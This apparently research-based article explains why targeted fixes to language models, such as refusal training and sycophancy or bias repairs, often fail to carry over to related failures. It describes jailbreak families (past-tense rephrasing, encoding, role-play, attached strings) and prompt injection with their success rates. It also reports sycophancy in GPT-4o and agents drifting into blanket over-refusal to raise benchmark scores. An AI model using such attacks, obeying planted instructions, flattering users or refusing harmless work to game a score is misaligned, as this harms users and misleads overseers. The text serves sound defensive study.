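# Why targeted behavioural fixes in language models fail to transfer to neighbouring failures

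## What a targeted fix is and how its transfer is measured

A targeted fix is further training, or a direct edit to a language model's internals, meant to remove one specific kind of undesired behaviour. Developers make such fixes for jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), false statements, social bias, flattery and many other problems. Often the targeted behaviour improves while others that look closely related don't change.

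In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants an instruction in a document or web page, and a model that was only supposed to process the page obeys it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce such failures. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. One team of agents got its scores from a single prompt-injection benchmark, a standard set of test cases. On that benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not used in their search, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

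Anyone who looked only at the first number would have thought the problem mostly solved. Fixes can transfer more broadly, though. When the agents worked against three to five benchmarks at once, combined into one score, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten kinds of failure studied.

### How developers build a chat model and where a fix enters

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned many patterns but does not yet behave like an assistant. Everything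 developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts, pairs each with a desired response, and adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then either trains the model directly to favour the preferred responses, or first trains a separate model to predict the judgements and uses its predictions as a reward. Reinforcement learning is the general method for training on rewards. The model generates responses, a rating process scores them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings can come from human judgement or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs.

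A fix can be added at any of these points, as extra examples in the fine-tuning data, a new reward, or a short additional round of training on the finished model, but it is rarely added alone. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In April 2025 such an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning prone to excessive agreement and flattery. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy that would have caught the problem. When behaviour changes after an ordinary product update, outsiders can therefore seldom tell which adjustment caused it without an experiment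 that adds only the fix.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates the steps that people otherwise take by hand to make a fix. The procedure starts from one example of bad behaviour. The model being fixed describes what in the query triggered the behaviour, and this description becomes the first hypothesis about which category of queries is likely to cause the same failure. An agent then generates new hypotheses, each differing from an existing one by at most two changes of structure or topic. For every hypothesis, it writes 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. Most of the hypotheses supply training and validation data, but the agent holds back about a tenth, chosen for being unlike the rest, as an out-of-distribution test (one that differs in kind from the training examples). The model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful queries, harmless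 queries and ordinary post-training data, and an agent adjusts the proportions over about 30 rounds. The goal is a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few needless refusals as possible.

The scope of the repair depends heavily on the hypotheses. If nobody thought of a query type two or three steps further from the original failure, the training data will contain no examples of it, and the model will improve on it only if the training generalises.

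### Targets and neighbours

The target failure is the behaviour that the developer trained or tuned the fix against. A neighbouring failure resembles the target and is also something the developer wants gone, but it is absent from the fix's training data. Transfer occurs when the fix also reduces a neighbouring failure, and negative transfer occurs when it makes one worse, as with the −11.9% above. To guard against negative transfer when repairing an early version of a large commercial model, Chen and colleagues treated ten failures jointly and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. Training can also spread harm, as in emergent misalignment, which *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as broad behavioural change after training on narrow, misaligned data.

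One kind of neighbouring failure is the same harm requested in a different form. A model may refuse a dangerous request put plainly but comply when the request is reworded, placed inside a role-play, or attached to a machine-generated string. Researchers group such attacks into jailbreak families, each built on one technique. If a developer trains a model only against role-play attacks, the attached-string family is a neighbour because it seeks the same forbidden content by another technique.

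In other cases, the neighbouring failure has the same form but involves different people or a different subject. A fix might remove gendered wording from a model's reference letters but leave its racial stereotypes unchanged, or teach a model to protect medical details but not financial ones. The developer wants the model to follow a general standard, such as equal treatment or discretion, but has supplied examples of only one application of it.

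A neighbouring failure can also be the same disposition (a regular tendency in what a model does) in another setting. Developers train models largely on conversations but increasingly deploy them as agents, which operate tools such as browsers, email and code. A model that ignores planted instructions when summarising a text in a chat window may still follow them when it reads an inbox and can send messages. The stakes are higher when the model is an agent because it can act on the planted instructions.

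These categories can overlap, since one new test may change the wrapping, the topic and the setting together. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the longer account of the study described above, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) similarly sort their unseen tests into new scenarios from the same benchmark, different datasets and different task formats. They also require each unseen test to involve the same mechanism as the training tests. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms that share the label "deception", so fixing one may not fix the other. Their success on all ten unseen tests is therefore evidence that fixes can transfer to failures with the same mechanism, but much weaker evidence that they transfer to failures that share only a label.

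People judge which failures are neighbours by looking at behaviour, but the network may not group them the same way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined two behaviours that both count as sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in which the activations can be pushed. Pushing along either direction made the corresponding behaviour more common and left the other nearly unchanged. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, which can look identical in the model's output, also had separate directions by the middle layers of the network.

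The steering experiments mostly used sums and simple facts. They also changed activations directly, whereas training might well change both behaviours together. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also finds separable internal representations for several modes of sycophancy, but these modes share a common direction and rely largely on overlapping circuitry. The safest inference is that a shared label is weak evidence that a fix for one behaviour will carry over to another.

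Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models protect a user's self-image when giving personal advice, for instance by endorsing bad conduct or accepting a doubtful premise. Among eight models, Gemini-1.5-Flash did this least and GPT-4o was among the worst, whereas an earlier study of agreement with factual errors ranked the two in the opposite order. Different prompts and graders may explain part of the reversal, but a model's factual sycophancy score would still have been a poor guide to its behaviour as an adviser.

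### Headroom closed

Raw gains are hard to compare across tests, because a model that already scores 0.90 on one test can gain at most 0.10 there. Chen and colleagues therefore divide each gain by the largest gain that was possible:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A value of 1 means a perfect score after the fix, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model got worse.

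In an invented example where a perfect score is 1, a fix raises the score on its target failure from 0.40 to 0.88. This is a gain of 0.48 out of a possible 0.60, so the fix works on its target, closing 0.80 of the headroom. It hardly transfers to a neighbouring failure, where the score rises from 0.50 to 0.53. This is a gain of 0.03 out of a possible 0.50, which closes 0.06 of the headroom.

Many studies report failure rates, for which a perfect score is zero. The formula then becomes the fall in the failure rate divided by the original rate. For example, after the repair by Zhang and colleagues, a Qwen model's failure rate on a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers dropped from 68.0% to 42.0%. That is 26 points out of 68, or 0.38 of the headroom, which counts as real transfer, although most of the failures remained.

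The measure has known faults, which physics teachers encountered first because they use the same ratio to judge how much a class has learned. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists several. The scale is lopsided, running from minus infinity to 1, and the measure is undefined when the starting score is perfect. It also depends on the starting score, and researchers have disagreed about the direction of that bias. The lopsided scale can make a small drop look severe. A drop of 0.03 from a starting score of 0.50 gives −0.06, while the same drop from 0.95 gives −0.60. Chen and colleagues limit these problems by including only benchmarks on which the untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.90.

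Sampling noise can also mislead. Their benchmarks average about 200 test examples, and at that size a score near 0.50 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way. The invented neighbour's rise from 0.50 to 0.53 could therefore easily be chance. Distinguishing small positive transfer from no transfer often requires a bigger test, and the ratio should always be reported with the raw scores and their margins.

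### Forgetting, weak fixes and blanket refusal

A model can score poorly on a neighbouring failure for reasons other than a narrow fix. One is forgetting, the loss of something the model could do before. Zhang and colleagues saw a severe case when they applied training settings that had worked well for a Qwen model to Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. Such a model may do badly on neighbouring tests because it does badly on most things. Running tests of general ability alongside the neighbouring tests will usually reveal this.

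de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that a later round of harmless fine-tuning could make a model forget a trained behaviour while leaving its general ability intact. Developers who test neighbouring failures only after such a round can't tell whether the fix never reached them or reached them and was then forgotten, so they need to test both before and after. In the paper's simplest experiment, transfer failed without any later training. The researchers trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, but it boxed its answers to other kinds of question only 10.3% of the time.

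Measuring transfer starts with the target's own score before and after the fix, because a fix that failed on its target has nothing to transfer. Such a failure is easy to overlook in published comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on sycophancy data from another group's earlier study. Its failure rate rose on their own tests, and it did worse on an outside benchmark. They give no score on the kind of example the older data was written to correct, so the results could reflect negative transfer or training that failed on its target.

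Conversely, blanket refusal can make a fix appear to transfer perfectly. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak family, so its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer) is always zero. Chen and colleagues found that their agents drifted towards blanket refusal when scored on a single jailbreak benchmark. On one such benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) had closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The most extreme rejected method produced a model that answered 6% of harmless requests, when 58% was needed to pass.

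Something similar can happen with other fixes. A model can avoid false statements by never committing to an answer, or avoid giving in to users by contradicting all of them. Zhang and colleagues guarded against the second problem by including conversations in which the user's correction was right and the model should accept it.

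## Refusal training that follows the form of a request

Jailbreaks are useful for studying narrow fixes because the same harmful request can take many forms. Researchers can hold the content constant, vary the form, and test which forms a fix works on.

### How a refusal becomes tied to a form

Developers usually train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. The harmful requests cover many topics but tend to be worded alike. Most are direct questions or commands in plain English and the present tense, and they contain words that rarely appear in harmless conversation.

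A model can fit these examples by learning to refuse whatever would help someone do harm, or by learning to refuse direct, present-tense requests that contain alarming words. Both rules give the same answer on every training example, so the examples can't favour the broader one. They give different answers only when someone makes the same request in a form missing from the training data.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms for which it has no refusal examples, and it follows them like any other instruction. Their clearest example used a text encoding that turns ordinary writing into a string of characters that looks like nonsense. GPT-4 answered 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain text, and 34% when the exchange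 was encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3% either way, because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded text. GPT-4 was capable enough to understand the encoded requests, but its refusal training didn't carry over to them, which is why Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

They also described another cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some attacks set these aims against each other, for instance by adding instructions that make a refusal hard to phrase. More varied refusal examples might not help much against these attacks, since the model may well have learned that the request is harmful and still give more weight to the added instructions. Many real attacks exploit both weaknesses, so a failure to transfer between jailbreak families does not always mean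 that the model failed to recognise a new form of request.

There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack in the study failed against it, including one that worked against GPT-4 on 75% of the requests. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control request placed inside the same role-play, which suggests that the role-play format itself triggered the refusal. Other kinds of attack still worked, and at least one succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests. It is a natural inference that the training caused this pattern, but outsiders can't confirm it because they can't inspect Anthropic's training data.

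### Repairing one rephrasing

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that far milder changes of form could also defeat refusal training. They rephrased harmful requests as questions about the past and counted an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts obtained a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for the rephrased ones, and a single attempt was enough 57% of the time.

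The study also compared the past-tense attack with an older one that attaches a machine-generated string to the request. Llama-3 70B judged the answers in this comparison, and it counted fewer as harmful than GPT-4 did. The newer GPT-4o resisted the older attack much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did not resist the past-tense attack any better. Strings taken from earlier work succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while the success rate of past-tense questions rose from 47% to 65%. By GPT-4's count, R2D2, a research model trained specifically to withstand attached strings, gave harmful answers to 98% of the past-tense requests, though it was already weak and complied with 23% of the direct ones.

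Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They produced 394 past-tense rephrasings of 50 harmful behaviours and paired each rephrasing with the same short refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in four proportions, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mixture, and tested the copies on 50 other behaviours. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on topics close to the harmful ones. The attack figures in the table are again based on GPT-4's judgements.

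| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 50 test behaviours, the 2% in the fourth row is a single request, so the last three mixtures did equally well against the attack and differ only in over-refusal. The smallest dose arguably gave the best result in the table, as it achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement and added just three points of over-refusal.

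The repair transferred to new topics, since none of the 50 test behaviours appeared in the training data. Whether it also transferred to new forms is unknown, because the researchers tested the repaired models only on present-tense and past-tense requests. Questions about the future were an obvious further test, since they had succeeded against the unrepaired GPT-3.5 Turbo 25% of the time, but the researchers didn't rerun that attack after the repair. The results would look the same whether the model had learned to refuse alarming questions about the past or had learned something more general about harm. The steep rise in over-refusal also suggests that the larger doses made the model readier to refuse anything near a sensitive topic, which may explain some of the fall in attack success.

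Refusal training often carries over from English to other languages, but less reliably to requests reworded in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this is because a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but has to represent different tenses differently. They didn't test this explanation, and any such similarity across languages has limits, since they also count rare languages among the forms that refusal training misses.

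The repair appears to work less well on other models. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated it on four open models, with refusals making up 5% or 30% of the data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the 5% share reduced attack success only from 51% to 47%, while refusals on a hard set of harmless requests rose from 12.9% to 38.8%. The 30% share reduced attack success to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of those harmless requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the 5% share was enough to stop the attack, but it cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 72.2% to 43.1%.

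Park and colleagues' own method targets the attack more precisely. It identifies attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) whose activity helps past-tense attacks succeed, dampens them while fine-tuning the model to refuse, and then removes the dampening. On Qwen this lowered attack success to 8% and preserved general knowledge. But even though the method targeted specific components, the model still refused many harmless requests, with over-refusal reaching 70.5%.

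### An unseen variant is not an unseen family

Developers who can't foresee every form of attack might watch for new ones and quickly repair the defence after each. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples such a repair needs. They chose six jailbreak families and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then tried to write imitations, with up to 1,000 attempts per family. The researchers used these imitations to fine-tune an input classifier, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the main one. They set its threshold so that it would block no more harmless prompts than before.

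Averaged over three main models, the classifier cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on what Peng and colleagues call out-of-distribution attacks. That is an excellent result from six examples, but much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, attack success across both tests averaged about 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations.

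The out-of-distribution attacks, however, were new variants of the same six families. The test used a different cipher for the family that hides requests in a cipher, and a different sort of document for the family that buries a request inside a document to be completed. Other variants added something to the original technique, such as a further instruction or deliberate misspellings. Some of these additions resembled techniques from the other families, of which the classifier's training data already held an example. Because all six families appeared in training, the 93.6% measures how well the defence works against an attacker who modifies a known method, and is not evidence of how well it works against one who uses a different method.

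One alternative defence in the study used a language model to write text-matching patterns, which block any prompt containing certain sequences of characters. After one example per attack family, these patterns cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, nearly as much as the classifier did, but they lost much more of their effect on variants of those attacks. Text-matching patterns capture little beyond the form of a prompt. The classifier had evidently learned something broader, though the experiment can't show whether that was the harmful intent or just a looser description of each technique.

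### Defences tested outside their training families

Testing transfer between families means leaving at least one technique out of training altogether. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, provide several such comparisons, along with a formal account of why a fix might stop short. Their starting point is adversarial training, which exposes a model to the most damaging inputs it can find and trains the model to refuse them. Ideally, a developer would minimise

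R_pop(θ) = E_(x,y)∼q [ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for a harmful response to it. The symbol q is the distribution of such pairs in natural language, and δ is a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. L is a loss that grows as the harmful response becomes more likely. The formula gives the model's average loss over everything people might write, when the representation of each prompt receives the worst permitted change. In practice the developer has only a finite set D of examples and minimises the average over those, R_emp(θ).

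A defence can fall short because the search for δ misses the worst change to a known prompt, or because D leaves out whole regions of q. Most work on adversarial training has gone into improving the search. But a better search around the prompts in D does not directly protect against a request phrased very differently from all of them, and Hu and colleagues argue that this is why simple rephrasings keep working.

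To fill in the missing regions, they used a second language model to generate varied, natural-sounding prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer. The table gives the attack success rates they measured for Llama-3-8B. "Worst-case changes" is adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts, "generated prompts" is training on the new prompts without the search for δ, and the last row combines the two.

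| Training | Attached strings | Randomly altered requests | Generated natural prompts | Any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst-case changes | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Worst-case training did transfer to some unseen attacks. It nearly eliminated successful attacks that used attached strings or randomly altered requests, although its training data contained neither. But it failed almost completely against fluent prompts of a different kind. Training on the generated prompts alone had the opposite weakness, so a developer who looked at only one column of the results could have judged either method a success.

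Combining the methods cut the share of harmful behaviours that any attack could obtain to 36%. The model's score for answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous was 0.464, the same as with worst-case training alone, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. Both scores had fallen from 0.660. But the largest improvement came on prompts from the same generator that supplied the training data, which is better evidence for the value of wider coverage than for transfer to a new family of attacks. Hu and colleagues also did not test past-tense questions, although they cite them as a reason for the work.

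Training worked better with more prompts, and with prompts that were more effective as attacks. When the researchers increased the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the share of generated-prompt attacks the model resisted rose from 46% to 78%. They also trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. The first resisted 78% of these attacks and the second 39%, and both were equally willing to answer harmless requests. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%, more than the model trained on 16 ineffective ones. Adding new forms seems to help little unless they would otherwise get past the model.

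### When plain requests were enough

Given all this, the results in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) are rather surprising. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and multiplies the output of a selected fifth of the attention heads by factors that depend on the prompt, strengthening some heads and weakening others. Training selects the heads and learns how to set the factors at the same time, from only 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless.

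In the main experiment, the harmful training examples were split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and attached strings. Five open models then rejected an average of 96.58% of 2,115 new harmful prompts of nine types. When all 15 harmful training examples were plain requests, the average was 96.44%.

The undefended models already rejected about 71.2%, so the gain is large but smaller than it appears from the headline number. Excluding plain requests, average rejection of the other eight types rose from 68.8% to 96.1%, closing 87% of the gap to full rejection. For human-written jailbreaks, it rose from 57.2% to 94.4%. The training therefore transferred to unseen families, although there are fewer families than the nine types. Six of the types use the same technique, attaching text optimised by a search algorithm. The other two are the human-written jailbreaks and prompts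 that an attacking model rewrites repeatedly until one works.

Over-refusal does not explain the difference from the tense repair. The version trained on plain requests wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless but alarming-looking requests, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models. That rise of under two points is too small to produce a gain of 27, and the models still answered 98.5% of ordinary requests.

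The part of the model that the training changes is a more plausible explanation. Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights on the three-family version of the same small dataset. Those models rejected 96.14% of attacks but answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues saw the same drift into blanket refusal in some of their agents' methods. Adjusting only a few heads avoided this problem. The choice of heads mattered less than letting the scaling factors vary with the prompt. The rejection rate was still 94.73% when the researchers used Park and colleagues' selection procedure and 92.26% when they scaled every head, but it fell to 82.87% when they fixed the factors.

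The comparison puts ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though, because that training included 15 harmless examples, whereas the lightest version of the tense repair mixed its 394 refusals with more than 19,000 ordinary conversations. Obidov and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the full weights on plain requests alone, so they can't show that such training would have transferred worse than theirs.

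The choice of attacks probably explains more. None of the nine types systematically changes the tense, translates the request or encodes it. Attached strings leave the original request in the prompt, and human-written jailbreaks often do too. A model that had become more likely to refuse plainly worded harmful requests could therefore resist these attacks, even if its refusals still depended on the plain wording. The worst-case training in Hu and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, because it stopped attached strings and random alterations but not prompts written from scratch.

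Results on repeatedly rewritten prompts fit less well with the idea that refusal training follows the form of a request. Rewriting can change the form a good deal, yet the defence trained on plain requests raised rejection of these prompts from 48.9% to 93.8%. When the attacker could adapt to the defended model's responses, average rejection fell to 81.5%. Rejection on Llama-3.1 was then 78.3%, not far above the 71.5% without any defence, but on Vicuna it was 92.3%, up from 47.2%. Something beyond the plain form must therefore have carried over in at least some of the models.

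Two experiments would do much to settle the matter. One is to train this defence on plain requests alone, then test it on past-tense, translated and encoded requests. The other is to fine-tune a model's full weights on plain requests with plenty of ordinary conversation, then repeat the nine original tests. If the defence failed on the changed forms, the attacks in the original tests were too close to plain requests to reveal the problem. If the defence succeeded and the fine-tuned model failed, the explanation would be what each method changes inside the model.

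## Bias fixes limited to one group or one kind of question

Training against social bias can be as narrow as refusal training. A model may reject a stereotype when someone asks about it directly, but still apply it when the question takes another form. A fix for stereotypes about one group may also do nothing for other groups, or make the model treat them worse.

### Opinions about a group and reactions to its dialect

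Bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group, and covert when the prompt contains only an indirect cue to the group, such as a dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds in twelve models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

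The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put a tweet written in African American English into a prompt about what its author tends to be like, and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. They then did the same with tweets in standardised American English. One version of the test used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". None of these prompts mentioned race. To test for overt bias, the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name.

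To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback. People had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the model's top adjectives rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, and words such as "aggressive" and "lazy" gave way to "brilliant" and "passionate". When dialect was the only cue, the average barely rose, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the top five adjectives were still all negative.

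The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models as a group convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standardised English 62.1% of the time. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of standardised English.

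Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers had filtered data and trained models against the racism they knew about, while hardly anyone was testing for dialect prejudice. They also say that human feedback can widen the gap between overt and covert bias. The gap widened here because overt bias improved and covert bias did not. Covert bias did not get significantly worse, but the comparison was small enough to miss a modest change in either direction. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, so we can't be certain that human feedback caused the result.

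### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a similar gap in Llama 3 70B and looked for its cause. They compared Meta's base model with the version aligned through post-training. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a statement, such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they gave it the same words and asked it to pair them. They matched the two sets of prompts for length, wording and content.

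On explicit prompts, an unbiased model should agree with almost none of the statements that link black to something bad, so the target score is 0%. Implicit prompts require the model to pair the words, so an unbiased model should link black with the negative word about half the time, which makes the target 50%.

| Llama 3 70B | Ideal | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
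| Implicit bias | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training therefore closed 84% of the gap to the ideal on explicit prompts. On implicit prompts that gap grew from 14.1 points to 41.4, which is severe negative transfer. However, the base model's explicit score of 49.6% could be little better than guesswork, because base models have had no training in answering rating questions.

Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" in a bare word-pairing task as colours, so it doesn't apply anything it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. Two variations on the prompts support this. When the researchers made it clear that the words meant colours, the implicit score was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, meaning the model leaned slightly the other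 way.

The aligned model did not show the usual stereotype when the words were names, even though pairing words is still an indirect test. Its training seems to have carried over from one kind of question to another as long as race was recognisable. Ambiguity about whether race was involved at all prevented this transfer.

If the model is interpreting "black" as a colour, the 91.4% may reflect the old association of black with darkness and evil rather than bias against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever its cause. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it makes the figure weaker evidence of racial prejudice than the dialect results, where the cue was how a person spoke.

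The researchers recorded the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B at "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts and inserted them into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color", so a positive score means the activations carry more of the colour meaning. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colour and −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, so its activations did not clearly favour either meaning.

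The smaller model is an imperfect stand-in for the 70B model. Both showed implicit bias after alignment, but the smaller model still showed explicit bias 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the aligned 8B model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 431 examples they wrote. In each example, the question used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated them as racial terms. The best version changed only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, much closer to the ideal of 50%, and explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. On BBQ, a separate set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, biased answers fell from 46.5% to 26.4%, which is 43% of the way to zero.

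This bias fix did carry over between kinds of question, since none of the training examples asked the model to pair words or rate statements. Recognising race may not have been the whole reason. Many of the training answers also discussed unequal treatment, so the model may have picked up a general habit of talking about fairness. When the researchers trained all the layers, explicit bias dropped to 0.5%, but the model failed to give a clear answer in 16.8% of its responses, compared with 0.7% before the repair and 3.7% for the best version.

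### An audit that mixes bias with refusal

A more recent audit may extend these findings to current models and many more groups. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including race, caste, religion and accent. The prompts came in seven formats, from open choices between two people to sentences for the model to finish. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards fall short.

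The scores don't plainly support their headline claim that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. When they answered, models made the stereotypical choice 98.0% of the time on an explicit task, choosing which person should get a job or a resource, and 81.5% of the time on an implicit one, completing sentences. Models refused the explicit task more often (16.1% against 9.7%), but not often enough to reverse the order. Even if every refusal counts as an unbiased answer, roughly 82% of responses to the explicit task are stereotypical, compared with 74% for the implicit task.

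Kumar and colleagues' clearest example has the same problem. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the explicit decisions and chose the stereotype in all the others, but its sentence completions were fairly balanced, at 57.4%. Some results, however, fit the claim. In another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype only 15.6% of the time.

The audit found that models refused fill-in-the-blank prompts about race 13.6% of the time when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that won't call a low-caste person "polluted" may still pick the high-caste person as "pure", which expresses the same ranking. One would expect this pattern if developers had trained mainly against insults, but the audit didn't test earlier versions of the models, so it can't show what any particular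 fix changed.

### Treating one group and testing the others

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested more directly how fixing one type of bias affects others. They applied fixes for one type at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and measured all four types before and after.

They used StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three continuations of a sentence. If the first sentence introduces a Hispanic neighbour, for example, the stereotypical continuation is that he doesn't speak English and the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and teaches. The third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. The benchmark yields two basic scores:

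stereotype score = percentage of items where the model finds the stereotypical continuation more likely than the anti-stereotypical one

coherence score = percentage of items where the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the irrelevant one

The ideal stereotype score is 50, which means no overall preference, and the ideal coherence score is 100. Chand and colleagues mostly report a combination of the two:

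combined score = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

The combined score penalises fixes that reduce bias by damaging the model, but it can also hide what has changed. In an invented example, a model starts with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, for a combined score of 72. A fix lowers the stereotype score to 55 and the coherence score to 78. The combined score falls to 70.2, although the model is less biased.

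Two of the four techniques were forms of steering. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated, for example, "He is" from "She is", and removed the component along that direction from one layer or from the last five. The third technique edited some of the model's weights, and the fourth added a prompt telling the model to avoid the bias. None of the four was ordinary fine-tuning.

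Across 160 combinations of model, technique and target, the combined score on the target improved significantly in only 20.6%. On untargeted biases, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. Weight editing did best on the target, lowering the stereotype score in 72.5% of runs. The other three techniques lowered it in 35% to 45% of runs, no better than chance.

These results are a good reason to test other groups after a fix, but they are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. Most of the fixes failed on their own target, so there was little improvement to transfer. Much of the harm also looks like general damage to the model's language. The combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when the target was profession and 3.20 when it was race, while the score for race itself fell by 1.70 when race was the target. Coherence dropped in seven of the ten models.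 But in many runs the target's stereotype score fell while another group's rose, so general damage can't explain all the results.

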